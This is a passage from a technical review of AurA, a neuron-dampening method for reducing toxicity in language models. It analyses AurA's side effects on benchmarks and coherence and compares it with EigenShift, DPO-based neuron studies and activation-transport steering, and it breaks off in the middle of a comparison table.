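The average never fell by more than 2.4 points, and Suau and colleagues conclude that AurA preserves these abilities. But on every model, TriviaQA scores fell and TruthfulQA scores rose, so the two changes partly cancel out in the average. On Falcon-40B, TriviaQA fell by 4.8 points and TruthfulQA rose by 5.3, leaving the average almost unchanged. HellaSwag scores also fell on all seven models, but by less than 2 points. No PIQA or SIQA score changed by more than 1.5 points, which is close to the margin of error.

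The gains on TruthfulQA may not be useful improvements. Losing knowledge could raise the score, because a model can't repeat a popular misconception it never learned. GPT-2 XL, by far the weakest model on trivia, scores higher on TruthfulQA than Falcon-7B, MPT-7B and MPT-30B. The two models that lost the most on TriviaQA, Falcon-7B and MPT-7B, are also among the three that gained the most on TruthfulQA. This pattern is only suggestive, and the gains could also come from casual web language having less influence on the models' output.

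Suau and colleagues examined Falcon-7B's drop from 38.2 to 22.7 on TriviaQA. The test accepts only exact matches, and the dampened model often wrote more than it needed to. When asked where baseball's Orioles come from, the original model answered "Baltimore", while the dampened model got no credit for a full sentence containing the same answer. When the researchers accepted any answer that contained the original model's answer, the drop shrank from 15.5 points to about 9.

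Wordiness therefore explains about 42% of the drop, a little less than the "at least half" that Suau and colleagues claim. The check may understate the remaining loss, because they seem to have credited partial matches in AurA's answers but not in the original model's. They report this check only for Falcon-7B, so we don't know how much of MPT-7B's 9.4-point drop comes from wordiness. Wordiness can also be a problem in itself, for example when a program requires a one-word answer.

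The remaining loss on TriviaQA might reflect a failure to produce answers rather than a loss of knowledge. TriviaQA requires the model to generate the answer, whereas a multiple-choice task only requires it to give the right option a higher probability than the others, and mild dampening may leave that ranking intact. Testing the same trivia questions in multiple-choice form would help to separate facts the model has lost from facts it retains but no longer produces.

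Perplexity is a poor measure of knowledge, as the results for Det-zero show. On Llama 2, the best version of Det-zero silenced 40,961 neurons, about 5% of those searched, and raised perplexity by almost as much as AurA did. But it lowered the TriviaQA score from 49.0 to 31.8, while AurA lowered it only to 46.4. On Mistral-7B, Det-zero had lower perplexity than AurA but lost more on TriviaQA, 6.5 points compared with 2.6. Anyone who chooses Det-zero for a gated model because of its lower toxicity should therefore also test the model's knowledge.

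### What human readers noticed

People judged the generated text in only one of the AurA paper's tests, the human evaluation. Suau and colleagues gave each of the seven models 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts from RTP and generated continuations with and without AurA. Five annotators, drawn at random from a pool of 108, compared each pair. They chose which continuation contained less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, and which read more as if it had been written together with the prompt. They could also answer that the two were the same.

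The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which annotators preferred each version. In the remaining comparisons, they saw no difference.

| Model | Less toxic: AurA | Less toxic: original | More coherent: AurA | More coherent: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 28 | 23 | 29 | 30 |
| MPT-7B | 36 | 12 | 15 | 34 |
| MPT-30B | 31 | 13 | 16 | 22 |
| Mistral-7B | 37 | 12 | 10 | 39 |
| Falcon-7B | 44 | 10 | 8 | 23 |
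| Falcon-40B | 34 | 15 | 14 | 28 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 37 | 10 | 7 | 50 |
| Average | 35 | 14 | 14 | 32 |

On average, annotators preferred AurA's text on toxicity about as often as they preferred the original on coherence, and by a similar margin. Suau and colleagues summarise the toxicity result as continuations that are about half as toxic, but a preference of 35 to 14 doesn't measure how much less toxic the text was. The loss of coherence was greatest in Llama 2, where annotators preferred the original in half of the comparisons and AurA's text in 7%.

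Wikipedia perplexity predicts these coherence results well. Ranking the seven models by their rise in perplexity and by the original's lead in coherence gives a correlation of 0.93 between the two rankings. This doesn't contradict the finding by Macocco and colleagues, because they measured the perplexity of generated text, which repetition can lower, whereas the Wikipedia text stays the same. Perplexity therefore seems useful for comparing AurA's damage across models, although seven models are few. But a rise in perplexity that looks small can come with a substantial loss of coherence. AurA's best-known result, a 2.2-fold fall in toxicity with a perplexity rise of only 0.72 points, comes from Mistral-7B, where annotators preferred the original's coherence by 39 to 10.

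Suau and colleagues mark all fourteen toxicity and coherence results as significant at the 1% level. For GPT-2 XL's coherence, this must be a mistake. The published statistics match a test of whether the three answers (AurA, original, same) were equally common. With 33.3 expected for each answer, GPT-2 XL's statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(29-33.3)^2+(30-33.3)^2+(41-33.3)^2}{33.3} \approx 2.66$$

It would have to exceed 9.21 to be significant at that level, and chance alone would produce a value of 2.66 or more about a quarter of the time.

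The test is also a poor choice, since it can give a significant result simply because many annotators saw no difference. A better test would leave out the ties and compare the two preferences directly. If we run this test and treat the percentages as counts out of 100 prompts, AurA's lead on toxicity is significant at the 5% level for every model except GPT-2 XL. The original's lead on coherence is significant for five models, all except GPT-2 XL and MPT-30B.

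### Is lower coherence the price of lower toxicity?

A polite continuation of an abusive sentence may not fit it well, so removing toxicity could unavoidably reduce coherence somewhat. Suau and colleagues write that coherence dropped more often when AurA had made a continuation less toxic, but their data only weakly support this. AurA's text was less toxic in 39% of the comparisons where it was less coherent, and in 40% of those where it was more coherent.

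From these figures and the overall results, we can calculate that AurA's text was less coherent in about 34% of the comparisons where it was less toxic, 26% of those where toxicity was the same, and 55% of those where it was more toxic. If polite replies to abusive prompts were the main cause of the lost coherence, the last figure should be the lowest. It seems more likely that dampening sometimes disrupts the text, which can make it either more or less toxic. Separate results for toxic and non-toxic prompts would be a more direct test, but Suau and colleagues don't report them.

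Some examples of AurA's effect show a model staying fluent while ignoring its context. In one, Falcon-7B-instruct was told not to say anything nice and to complete a sentence about giraffes. The original model called giraffes ugly, stupid and overrated, while the model with AurA described them as large, hoofed mammals. Most people would consider the second answer an improvement, but it no longer follows the instruction.

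### Why dampening harms other abilities

A neuron that responds to toxic text usually responds to other things too, and AurA scales down all of its responses. In *CANS*, a study of how to change a model's behaviour without harming its abilities, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the loss of ability to such neurons. They sorted neurons in Llama 3 (8B) into groups of 8,000 by how strongly the neurons affect the model's predictions on general text, then doubled the activations of one group at a time. The model tended to lose more ability when the group had a stronger effect on those predictions.

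AurA's formula doesn't include how much a neuron matters for non-toxic text. Two neurons with an AUROC of 0.8 both get a factor of 0.4, even if one matters for almost every sentence and the other only for insults.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found that masking just three neurons in a model with 72 billion parameters reduced its scores to zero on tests of knowledge, code and mathematics. The damage came suddenly rather than gradually. AurA never fully silences a neuron, so it may avoid this kind of failure even when it dampens an important one. Excluding such neurons from dampening would still be a sensible precaution.

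The number of neurons dampened may matter too. AurA dampens more than a quarter of the neurons searched in Falcon-7B, most of them only slightly. The weaker experts are important as a group, since halving or silencing every neuron above chance wrecks MPT-7B. Of three similar-sized models that Suau and colleagues compare, Falcon-7B is dampened the most in total, and Mistral-7B has the fewest experts relative to its size. Falcon-7B lost 15.5 points on TriviaQA, MPT-7B lost 9.4 and Mistral-7B lost 2.6, so the total amount of dampening could explain the loss of knowledge.

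It can't explain the loss of coherence, which was worse in Mistral-7B than in Falcon-7B. Llama 2 and Mistral-7B lost the most coherence, and they are the two models with gated MLPs, where several dampening factors can act on the same signal. Compounding of these factors is therefore a plausible cause, but nobody has isolated its effect.

Later work on other interventions suggests that some of the damage is avoidable. The classifiers that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used to spare harmless tokens also preserved more of a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, at any given level of toxicity. *GAPS* (2026) describes a further refinement, gates that turn the intervention on or off separately for each dimension of the model's internal state. With the gates, Gemma 3 (4B) kept substantially more of its MMLU score at the same level of toxicity, but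 the gates made little difference to Qwen3 (1.7B)'s score.

### Abilities that the 2024 tests left out

The 2024 experiments tested short continuations, short answers and multiple-choice questions, but not code, mathematics or text of several paragraphs. Long text is a particular concern because the model builds on its own output, so small errors can build up. The effect of dampening on answer length has also varied so far. Falcon-7B's answers became longer, but Wang and colleagues found that AurA's formula could cut an image-and-text model's answers short.

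Wu and colleagues provide some of the missing measurements. They ran AurA on Qwen3-4B, a newer model, and tested it on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. The model's toxicity rate on RTP fell from 19.17% to 10.83%, while its average score on the three tests fell by 1.48 points, a fairly small loss. However, an average of three tests can hide opposite changes, just as an average of five can. Macocco and colleagues also point out that MMLU is multiple-choice, so it can't be used to measure changes in the text a model writes.

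AurA can also do far more damage when researchers use it for another purpose. Wu and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 to stop the model from complying with harmful requests. The share of successful attacks fell to 0%, but the average score on the three tests fell to 12.25%. Random guessing on MMLU alone would score about 25%, so the model had lost nearly all the abilities that these tests measure. The 0% attack rate therefore means very little, because a model this damaged can't write a useful answer to any request. The formula was the same as for toxicity, so using that formula doesn't guarantee mild side effects.

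The ability to handle toxic language for legitimate reasons is also untested. A moderator may want a summary of a threatening message, a historian may need to quote racist propaganda, and a novelist may want a cruel character to sound cruel. AurA makes abusive wording less probable whatever the purpose, and Suau and colleagues count this as a success. Models may therefore quote toxic text less accurately, perhaps especially Llama 2, whose perplexity on toxic comments rose by far the most. Their ability to recognise abuse may decline less, because dampening weakens the signals they use to detect it without removing them. Researchers could test this simply by asking a model to classify, quote and summarise the same abusive messages with and without AurA.

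## Does a neuron that detects toxic text also produce it?

AurA selects neurons by what they respond to, but it aims to change what the model writes. Suau and colleagues argue that a model also uses its detectors to predict how a text continues. They have some evidence for this. Forcing a concept's expert neurons on can bring that concept into the text, and dampening toxicity experts lowers toxicity while dampening random neurons doesn't. But both results are about groups of neurons, so they don't show how many of the 170,256 neurons that AurA dampens in MPT-7B help produce toxic text and how many only respond to it.

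### What a neuron reads and what it writes

Leaving out the bias, an MLP's output is a sum with one term for each neuron in the expanding layer:

$$y = \sum_i m_i\,v_i$$

AurA ranks a neuron only by what activates it. When active, the neuron adds $m_i v_i$ to the model's internal state, where $m_i$ is its activation after the non-linear function and $v_i$ is its output vector, a fixed column of the contracting layer's matrix. If $w$ is a direction in that state that goes with toxic text, the neuron's direct contribution to toxicity is $m_i\,(v_i \cdot w)$.

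Suppose three neurons all have an activation of 3 on insults and an AUROC of 0.9, and their values of $v_i \cdot w$ are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The first adds 1.5 to the toxicity direction, the second adds nothing, and the third subtracts 1.5, perhaps because it makes a calming reply more likely. AurA gives all three a factor of 0.2. If their activations are multiplied by that factor, the contributions become 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The total stays at 0, so the dampening has no net effect on the toxicity direction.

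A neuron that doesn't directly promote toxic words can still help produce toxic text, because later layers use its output. For example, an early neuron might respond to an insult and activate a later one that makes another insult more likely. This indirect effect is enough for the argument behind AurA. A neuron can therefore both detect toxic text and help produce it, and its output vector alone isn't enough to determine its role.

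A neuron in the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 (8B) shows how different a neuron's input and output can look. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it adds the name "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron's activation is also negative when its gate is open, so it adds the opposite of its output vector. AurA looks for high values, so it could easily overlook a toxic neuron of this kind.

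### How reliable is one neuron's score?

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) make the most direct criticism of AurA on this point in *Redefining Experts*. They argue that single neurons are unreliable detectors, and that AurA fails to distinguish "detection experts", which recognise toxic text, from "generation experts", which produce it.

For the first claim, they scored neurons in BERT, BART, Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model on the English Jigsaw comments, and neurons in four Chinese models on ToxiCN, which contains posts from the Chinese forum Tieba. For comparison, they also scored whole layers. They took a layer's internal representation of every text, had a clustering algorithm split the texts into two groups without seeing the labels, and checked how well the groups matched the labels. On Jigsaw, the average AUROC was 0.55 for neurons and 0.63 for layers. On ToxiCN, it was 0.57 for neurons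 and 0.61 for layers.

The comparison is weaker evidence against AurA than it looks. Only 11% to 23% of the neurons in the four English-language models score above 0.5, so the 0.55 average must cover only those neurons, most of which are weak detectors. The best neurons in the AurA experiments scored between 0.85 and 0.9, far above any layer here. The layer scores are probably also too low, because clustering without labels may split the texts by topic or length instead of toxicity.

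Shaik and colleagues also point out how quickly the experts disappear as the cut-off rises:

| Model | AUROC above 0.50 | above 0.52 | above 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.1% | 7.1% | 3.7% |
| BART | 19.9% | 11.6% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 18.6% | 12.8% | 7.1% |
| Mistral | 23.0% | 16.3% | 9.5% |

They conclude that many so-called experts are indistinguishable from chance. That is fair for a neuron with an AUROC of 0.505. But they sampled 6,090 toxic comments, and with as many non-toxic ones the standard error would be about 0.005, which puts a neuron at 0.55 more than nine standard errors above chance. Such a neuron detects toxicity weakly, but better than chance, and AurA's formula already allows for this by leaving it 90% of its pre-activation.

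None of these figures measures stability, which was the original complaint. Measuring it would require scoring the same neurons on two separate sets of comments and checking whether the same ones score highest. Shaik and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to distrust expert neurons. A neuron outputs a single number, which they consider too little to represent a concept, and many models train with "dropout", which switches neurons off at random so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. The first reason is weak, since a single number is enough to separate toxic from non-toxic text. The second is a good reason to expect the concept to be spread across many neurons, which is a problem for Det-zero when applied to only a few neurons, but less of one for AurA.

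In the models that generate text, the layers that best separated toxic from non-toxic text lay roughly 60% to 80% of the way through the network, and the last layers did worse. This is the paper's most useful finding for distinguishing detection from generation, as it fits a picture in which a model first interprets its input and then selects the next token.

### EigenShift

If the last step determines which words the model produces, one could intervene there and leave the detectors alone. Shaik and colleagues propose a method based on this idea, EigenShift, which changes only the output layer. This layer is a matrix $W$ that turns the model's final internal state $h$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama 2, it turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores.

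A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites the matrix as a sum of components:

$$Wh = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot h)\,u_i$$

Each component measures how far $h$ points along a direction $v_i$ (here a direction in the final state, not an MLP neuron's output vector), multiplies the result by a strength $\sigma_i$, and raises or lowers the scores of all tokens in the pattern $u_i$. To find the components tied to toxicity, Shaik and colleagues let the model write, use a classifier to mark the toxic tokens, and take the internal state just before each one. They compare those states with states from non-toxic text:

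$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{toxic}}[v_i \cdot h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{non-toxic}}[v_i \cdot h]$$

Then they multiply the strengths of the $k$ components with the highest $\Delta_i$ by a factor $\alpha$ below 1 and reassemble the matrix. The edited model runs as fast as the original. If a component had added 2 to an insult's score, setting $\alpha$ to 0 would divide the insult's odds relative to an unaffected token by $e^2$, or about 7.

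Shaik and colleagues reran AurA on the same models for comparison. The toxicity rates below come from RealToxicityPrompts, and perplexity is on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Toxicity: original | AurA | EigenShift | Perplexity: original | AurA | EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 11.13% | 3.59% | 4.71% | 6.23 | 19.30 | 9.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.89% | 6.75% | 4.65% | 6.26 | 8.26 | 9.89 |
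| GPT-2 XL | 8.80% | 8.10% | 8.01% | 22.14 | 20.64 | 21.97 |
| MPT-7B | 11.13% | 2.83% | 2.33% | 6.80 | 7.66 | 6.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 9.74% | 2.91% | 3.24% | 8.99 | 10.29 | 9.33 |

EigenShift beats AurA on both toxicity and perplexity only on MPT-7B. On each of the other four models, one method has lower toxicity and the other has lower perplexity. Shaik and colleagues combine the two measures into a score, the harmonic mean of the reduction in toxicity and a term that shrinks as perplexity changes. In their results, EigenShift has the higher score on four of the five models. It should lead on all five, because they list AurA's toxicity reduction on MPT-7B as 99.75% when the toxicity rates they report give 75%. With that correction, EigenShift scores 88% on MPT-7B and AurA scores 81%.

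A bigger problem is that the rerun didn't reproduce AurA's original results. In all five models, AurA changed perplexity by at least twice as much, in percentage terms, as it did in the experiments by Suau and colleagues. Perplexity on Llama 2 tripled, whereas in the original experiments it went from 5.98 to 7.96. Something in the new implementation must differ, though it's hard to say what. With the original figure, AurA would do less damage to Llama 2 than EigenShift does. The gap was even larger for Det-zero, which gave Llama 2 a perplexity above 43,000 in the rerun, while the tuned version in the AurA paper added less than 2 points.

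EigenShift also worked on a larger model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, where it roughly halved the toxicity rate, from 11.20% to 5.50%, and raised perplexity only from 4.49 to 4.70. On the five smaller models, accuracy on three MMLU subjects rose or fell by at most three points.

### Do the results support the distinction?

EigenShift doesn't change any MLP neuron, so each neuron responds to a given text exactly as before, yet the model writes less abuse. Reducing toxic output therefore doesn't require weakening the detectors. The detectors may still contribute to toxic output, though, and AurA's results suggest that some of them do.

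The claim that toxic generation has its own components in the output layer is harder to accept, because of what Shaik and colleagues found when they varied the settings on Llama 2. Completely removing the top 5 components gave a toxicity rate of 9.42%, and removing the top 410, a tenth of the total, gave 9.21%. The rate fell to 4.71% only when they removed 1,024 components, a quarter of the total, and by then perplexity had risen by 58%. If a few components were responsible for toxic words, removing the first few hundred should have had a larger effect.

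The same runs cast doubt on the size of the reduction. Weakening 5 components by a tenth left perplexity unchanged at 6.23 and can hardly have affected the model's choice of words, but the toxicity rate was 9.28%, well below the 11.13% listed for the original model. The 11.13% figure may come from a different run or sample. Against a baseline of about 9.3%, the best setting reduces toxicity by about half, rather than the 58% that Shaik and colleagues report.

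The selection rule may partly explain the weak effect of the top components. Reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged but reverses the sign of $\Delta_i$. The software's choice of sign is arbitrary, so a component strongly tied to toxicity can end up at either the top or the bottom of the list. Ranking by the absolute value of $\Delta_i$ would fix this.

EigenShift also identifies its "generation experts" by their inputs. The score $\Delta_i$ measures how the input to a component differs before toxic tokens, much as AUROC measures how a neuron's activation differs on toxic comments. It does not use $u_i$, the tokens that the component promotes. However, EigenShift takes its measurements when the model is about to generate toxic text itself, whereas AurA takes them while the model processes other people's comments. This is probably an improvement, and AurA could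 adopt it by scoring neurons on the model's own continuations.

Shaik and colleagues do not measure how well a model detects toxic text before and after either intervention, so they have no direct evidence for their claim that AurA damages this ability. A model edited with EigenShift might also do worse when asked whether a comment is toxic, because its answer has to pass through the edited layer.

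### Finding toxic neurons by what they write

An alternative to AurA's ranking starts from the neurons' output vectors. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* for GPT-2 Medium, Llama 3.1 (8B), Gemma 2 (2B) and Mistral-7B. They trained a linear classifier on the model's final internal state to separate toxic from non-toxic Jigsaw comments. The classifier's weights form a direction $w$. They counted neurons as toxic if their output vectors were among those most closely aligned with $w$, measured by cosine similarity.

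The classifiers were more than 91% accurate, but this is weak evidence if the comments were as unbalanced as the Jigsaw comments that Shaik and colleagues describe, where a classifier that labeled every comment harmless would be 90% accurate. Better evidence is that the directions correspond mostly to swear words in the vocabulary. Subtracting the direction from the internal state also lowered average toxicity scores by 31% to 47%.

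Yang and colleagues wanted to explain direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training models on human preferences. Each training prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected continuation, and the training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In 2024 Lee and colleagues had proposed that DPO reduces toxicity by turning down a small number of neurons with toxic output vectors. If they were right, that would be encouraging for anyone who wants to turn down such neurons by hand.

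Yang and colleagues trained each model with DPO on 24,576 pairs. Then, in the original model, they fixed the activations of the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity direction at their average values after DPO, and left everything else unchanged. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, this reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 and 2.5% in Gemma 2. Keeping only neurons whose output vectors correspond to recognisably toxic words left 59 in GPT-2 Medium, which accounted for 20% of the effect, and between 3 and 14 in each of the three newer models, which accounted for at most 2%.

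DPO instead makes small changes almost everywhere. The average shift in activation ranged from 0.66% in Llama 3.1 to 16.71% in Mistral-7B. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all neurons contributed less to the toxicity direction, and the rest contributed more. These opposing changes mostly cancel out, leaving a net fall in toxicity.

### The four groups, and what dampening does to them

Yang and colleagues divide the helpful neurons, those that contribute less toxicity after DPO, into four groups. The groups depend on whether the output vector points towards toxicity or away from it, and on whether the activation was positive or negative before training. AurA can't imitate all four changes, because multiplying an activation by a factor between 0 and 1 always moves it towards zero:

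| Output vector | Activation before DPO | What DPO does | What a factor below 1 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Lowers it, so less toxicity | Less toxicity |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Raises it, so less toxicity | Less toxicity |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Lowers it further, so less toxicity | More toxicity |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Raises it further, so less toxicity | More toxicity |

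The neurons in the last two groups already reduced toxicity. DPO strengthens them, while dampening weakens them. How much this matters depends on the model. The next table gives average toxicity scores from Detoxify, where lower is better.

| Model | Original | DPO | First two groups only | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.465 | 0.278 |
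| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.307 | 0.138 |

Setting all four groups to their values after DPO lowers toxicity more than DPO itself in two models and nearly as much in the other two. It can lower toxicity more because the four groups leave out every neuron that DPO moved in the wrong direction. Dampening could in principle imitate the changes to the first two groups, which alone account for 98% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, a little over 60% in Gemma 2 and Mistral-7B, and only 12% in Llama 3.1. So dampening could in principle reproduce much of DPO's effect in the first three models, but most of the effect in Llama 3.1 depends on strengthening neurons, which AurA never does.

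This is a rough guide, because AurA doesn't distinguish between the groups. It selects neurons for their high values on toxic text, so it will tend to pick those with positive activations, whichever way their output vectors point. Some of these will respond to toxic text by steering the model away from it. AurA still lowers toxicity, which suggests that, among the neurons it dampens most, those that promote toxicity directly or indirectly outweigh those that oppose it. The comparison also ignores GELU's effect on strongly negative pre-activations in GPT-2.

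Neuron dampening could do more than the figure of 2.5% to 24% suggests, because that figure covers only 256 neurons, while AurA dampens 238,786 in Mistral-7B. The figure also depends on the values that DPO gave those neurons. If DPO hardly changed a neuron's value, copying the new value into the original model will have little effect, even if silencing the neuron would have a large one. AurA makes much larger changes, scaling the best detectors by factors as low as about 0.2.

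The study raises more doubt about methods that act on a small set of top neurons, such as Det-zero and DAMP. It suggests that toxicity in the newer models depends on many small contributions, which is a reason to dampen many neurons, as AurA does. But Det-zero worked best on Mistral-7B and Llama 2, with up to 40,961 neurons, so the doubt would apply only to sets of a few hundred neurons, not tens of thousands.

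Yang and colleagues also used their explanation to design an intervention that shifts activations across the MLP layers during generation, in a direction that depends on how each neuron's output vector is oriented relative to toxicity. It needs no preference data and doesn't change the weights. With the setting that best preserved the text, it reduced toxicity as much as DPO on Llama 3.1 and more than DPO on the other three models. On Mistral-7B, the toxicity score was 0.125, compared with 0.191 for DPO. Perplexity was lower than DPO's on all four models. On Llama 3.1, DPO raised it from 7.0 to 14.7, while the intervention raised it only to 7.1. However, the intervention did worse than DPO on a second measure of quality, the overlap between the model's predictions and real Wikipedia sentences. On Llama 3.1, this fell from 0.225 to 0.196 with the intervention and to 0.221 with DPO.

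These results, like AurA's, depend partly on Jigsaw's labels, which were used for both the toxicity direction and the Detoxify classifier. The results still make a decent case for using the output vectors. But a neuron's direct contribution is only part of its effect. Yang and colleagues measured that contribution against the final internal state and found negligible changes in roughly the first ten layers. An early neuron that activates toxic neurons in later layers could easily score near zero.

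Combining the two kinds of evidence seems sensible. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, select neurons in openly available models by both what activates them and what they contribute to the output. Steering with these neurons' output vectors changed the models' behaviour about as well as methods that need training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. For AurA, a simple version would dampen a neuron only if it scores well on toxic comments and its usual contribution doesn't point away from toxicity. This would spare the neurons in the toy example that push the output away from abuse.

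### Does a neuron have one job?

This report has so far treated each neuron as having a single role that a single factor can turn down. For several years, most interpretability researchers doubted this. They usually explained neurons that respond to unrelated things by "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neuron. If so, dampening a toxicity expert would also dampen any other concepts that share the neuron.

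In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who had helped establish that view, argued against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He thinks the apparent mixtures mostly grow out of a single idea. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to combine the *Titanic* with unrelated subjects, but often it was predicting the word "boat". The tool that described this neuron used only the preceding text, so it missed the prediction.

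Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and still sees several of the examples as mixtures, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He also worries that one may understand part of what a neuron does without any guarantee that the picture is complete, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. This second objection is more serious for dampening, because scaling a neuron's weights affects every use of the neuron, including those nobody has noticed.

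Even if Cammarata is right, that only partly supports AurA. Dampening one of the strongest experts, such as a neuron that mainly represents insults, should mostly affect insults and closely related language. But a quarter of a model's neurons can't all mainly represent toxicity. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.55 presumably responds to something else that is slightly more common in toxic comments, such as the word "you", and AurA weakens that response. A higher cut-off therefore makes more sense if Cammarata is right than if every neuron mixes unrelated meanings. GPT-2 XL, the one model that both Cammarata and Suau and colleagues examined, also seems to have a smaller share of neurons with one main meaning than newer models do. Hindustan Times reports a share of about 70% in a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons.

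Strong activations seem to matter much more than weak ones. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in a newer Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles. If strong activations also matter much more in the models in the AurA experiments, AUROC has a weakness as a guide to dampening, because it weights the order of weak activations as heavily as the order of strong ones. AurA would then apply too little dampening to a neuron that detects a single slur and has an AUROC of only 0.60, since nearly all of that neuron's influence may be on toxic text.

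The dispute also doesn't cover a fifth of what AurA changes in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata, Nanda and Goodfire's researchers are discussing the 307,200 neurons between the two linear layers. AurA also scales the 76,800 outputs of the contracting layers. Scaling one of these outputs weakens part of what every neuron in the block writes, no matter how clean those neurons are.

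## How does neuron dampening compare with other detoxification methods?

The closest alternatives to AurA also change a model's activations while it generates text. In direct tests so far, the best of them removed more toxicity than AurA but did somewhat more damage to the model. Most of this evidence comes from Rodríguez and colleagues, who tested Activation Transport (AcT) against AurA on two newer models. Four of them also co-authored AurA. Most other recent detoxification papers don't test against AurA, so they are more useful for understanding the alternatives than for ranking them against it.

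### Multiplying and adding

A neuron takes one range of values on toxic text and another on non-toxic text. AcT tries to move the first set of values onto the second, using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Rodríguez and colleagues show that many earlier methods are simpler versions of the same idea, because each of them replaces an activation $a$ with

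$$T(a) = w\,a + b$$

AurA sets $w$ according to how well the neuron detects toxicity and sets $b$ to 0. Mean-shift steering leaves $w$ at 1 and adds the difference between the non-toxic average and the toxic average. Linear-AcT, the main version of AcT, fits both numbers. It sorts the neuron's values on $n$ toxic sentences ($s_1 \le \dots \le s_n$) and on $n$ non-toxic ones ($t_1 \le \dots \le t_n$), pairs the lowest with the lowest and so on up to the highest, and finds the straight line that best maps each $s_i$ to its $t_i$. With $\bar s$ and $\bar t$ as the averages, the least-squares solution is

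$$w = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}, \qquad b = \bar t - w\,\bar s$$

If a neuron takes the values 1, 2 and 3 on three toxic sentences and 0, 0.6 and 1.2 on three non-toxic ones, its AUROC is 8/9, so AurA's dampening factor is 0.22.

| Method | $w$ | $b$ | The toxic values 1, 2, 3 become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Det-zero | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| AurA | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22, 0.44, 0.67 |
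| Mean shift | 1 | −1.4 | −0.4, 0.6, 1.6 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0, 0.6, 1.2 |

Only Linear-AcT reproduces the non-toxic values. Rodríguez and colleagues' main criticism of earlier methods is that they don't preserve the distribution of activations that the model saw in training. Later layers may then receive inputs unlike any they have learned to handle. The criticism fits the mean shift best, since −0.4 and 1.6 both lie outside the non-toxic range. AurA's values stay inside it in this example but bunch together near zero. AurA can also move values outside the non-toxic range if a neuron's normal values lie far from zero.

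They also criticize AurA for having no strength setting like AcT's $\lambda$, which runs from 0 to 1. Mean-shift methods usually have a strength setting too, but it multiplies $b$ and has no natural upper limit, so users have to search for a good value for each model.

Linear-AcT has its own weakness, which is that it applies the same maps to harmless text. The formula turns the non-toxic values 0, 0.6 and 1.2 into −0.6, −0.24 and 0.12. To limit this, Rodríguez and colleagues transport a value only if it lies within the range they observed on toxic sentences, here 1 to 3. The values 0 and 0.6 then stay the same, but 1.2 still drops to 0.12, which puts it below 0.6. AurA never changes the order of a neuron's values. A plain multiplication and addition can also be folded into the fixed weights of a neighbouring linear layer, but the range check can't, because it depends on the activation.

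### Direct tests against AurA

Rodríguez and colleagues tested Gemma 2 (2B) and Llama 3 (8B) on 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and repeated the experiment five times. They used the same RoBERTa classifier as the AurA paper but measured the share of continuations it flagged. They compared AurA, Linear-AcT, Mean-AcT (a mean-shift version of Linear-AcT) and ITI-C, which pushes activations across the boundary of a linear classifier that separates toxic from non-toxic sentences.

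The table includes two other tests of AurA. Suau and colleagues compared it with DExperts on GPT-2 XL, and Wu and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-4B.

| Model | Toxicity measure | Method | Toxicity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | Share of continuations, RoBERTa classifier | None | 4.17% | Perplexity 13.98, MMLU 53.1 |
| | | AurA | 2.12% | Perplexity +0.21, MMLU −0.1 |
| | | ITI-C | 0.74% | Perplexity +0.92, MMLU −0.5 |
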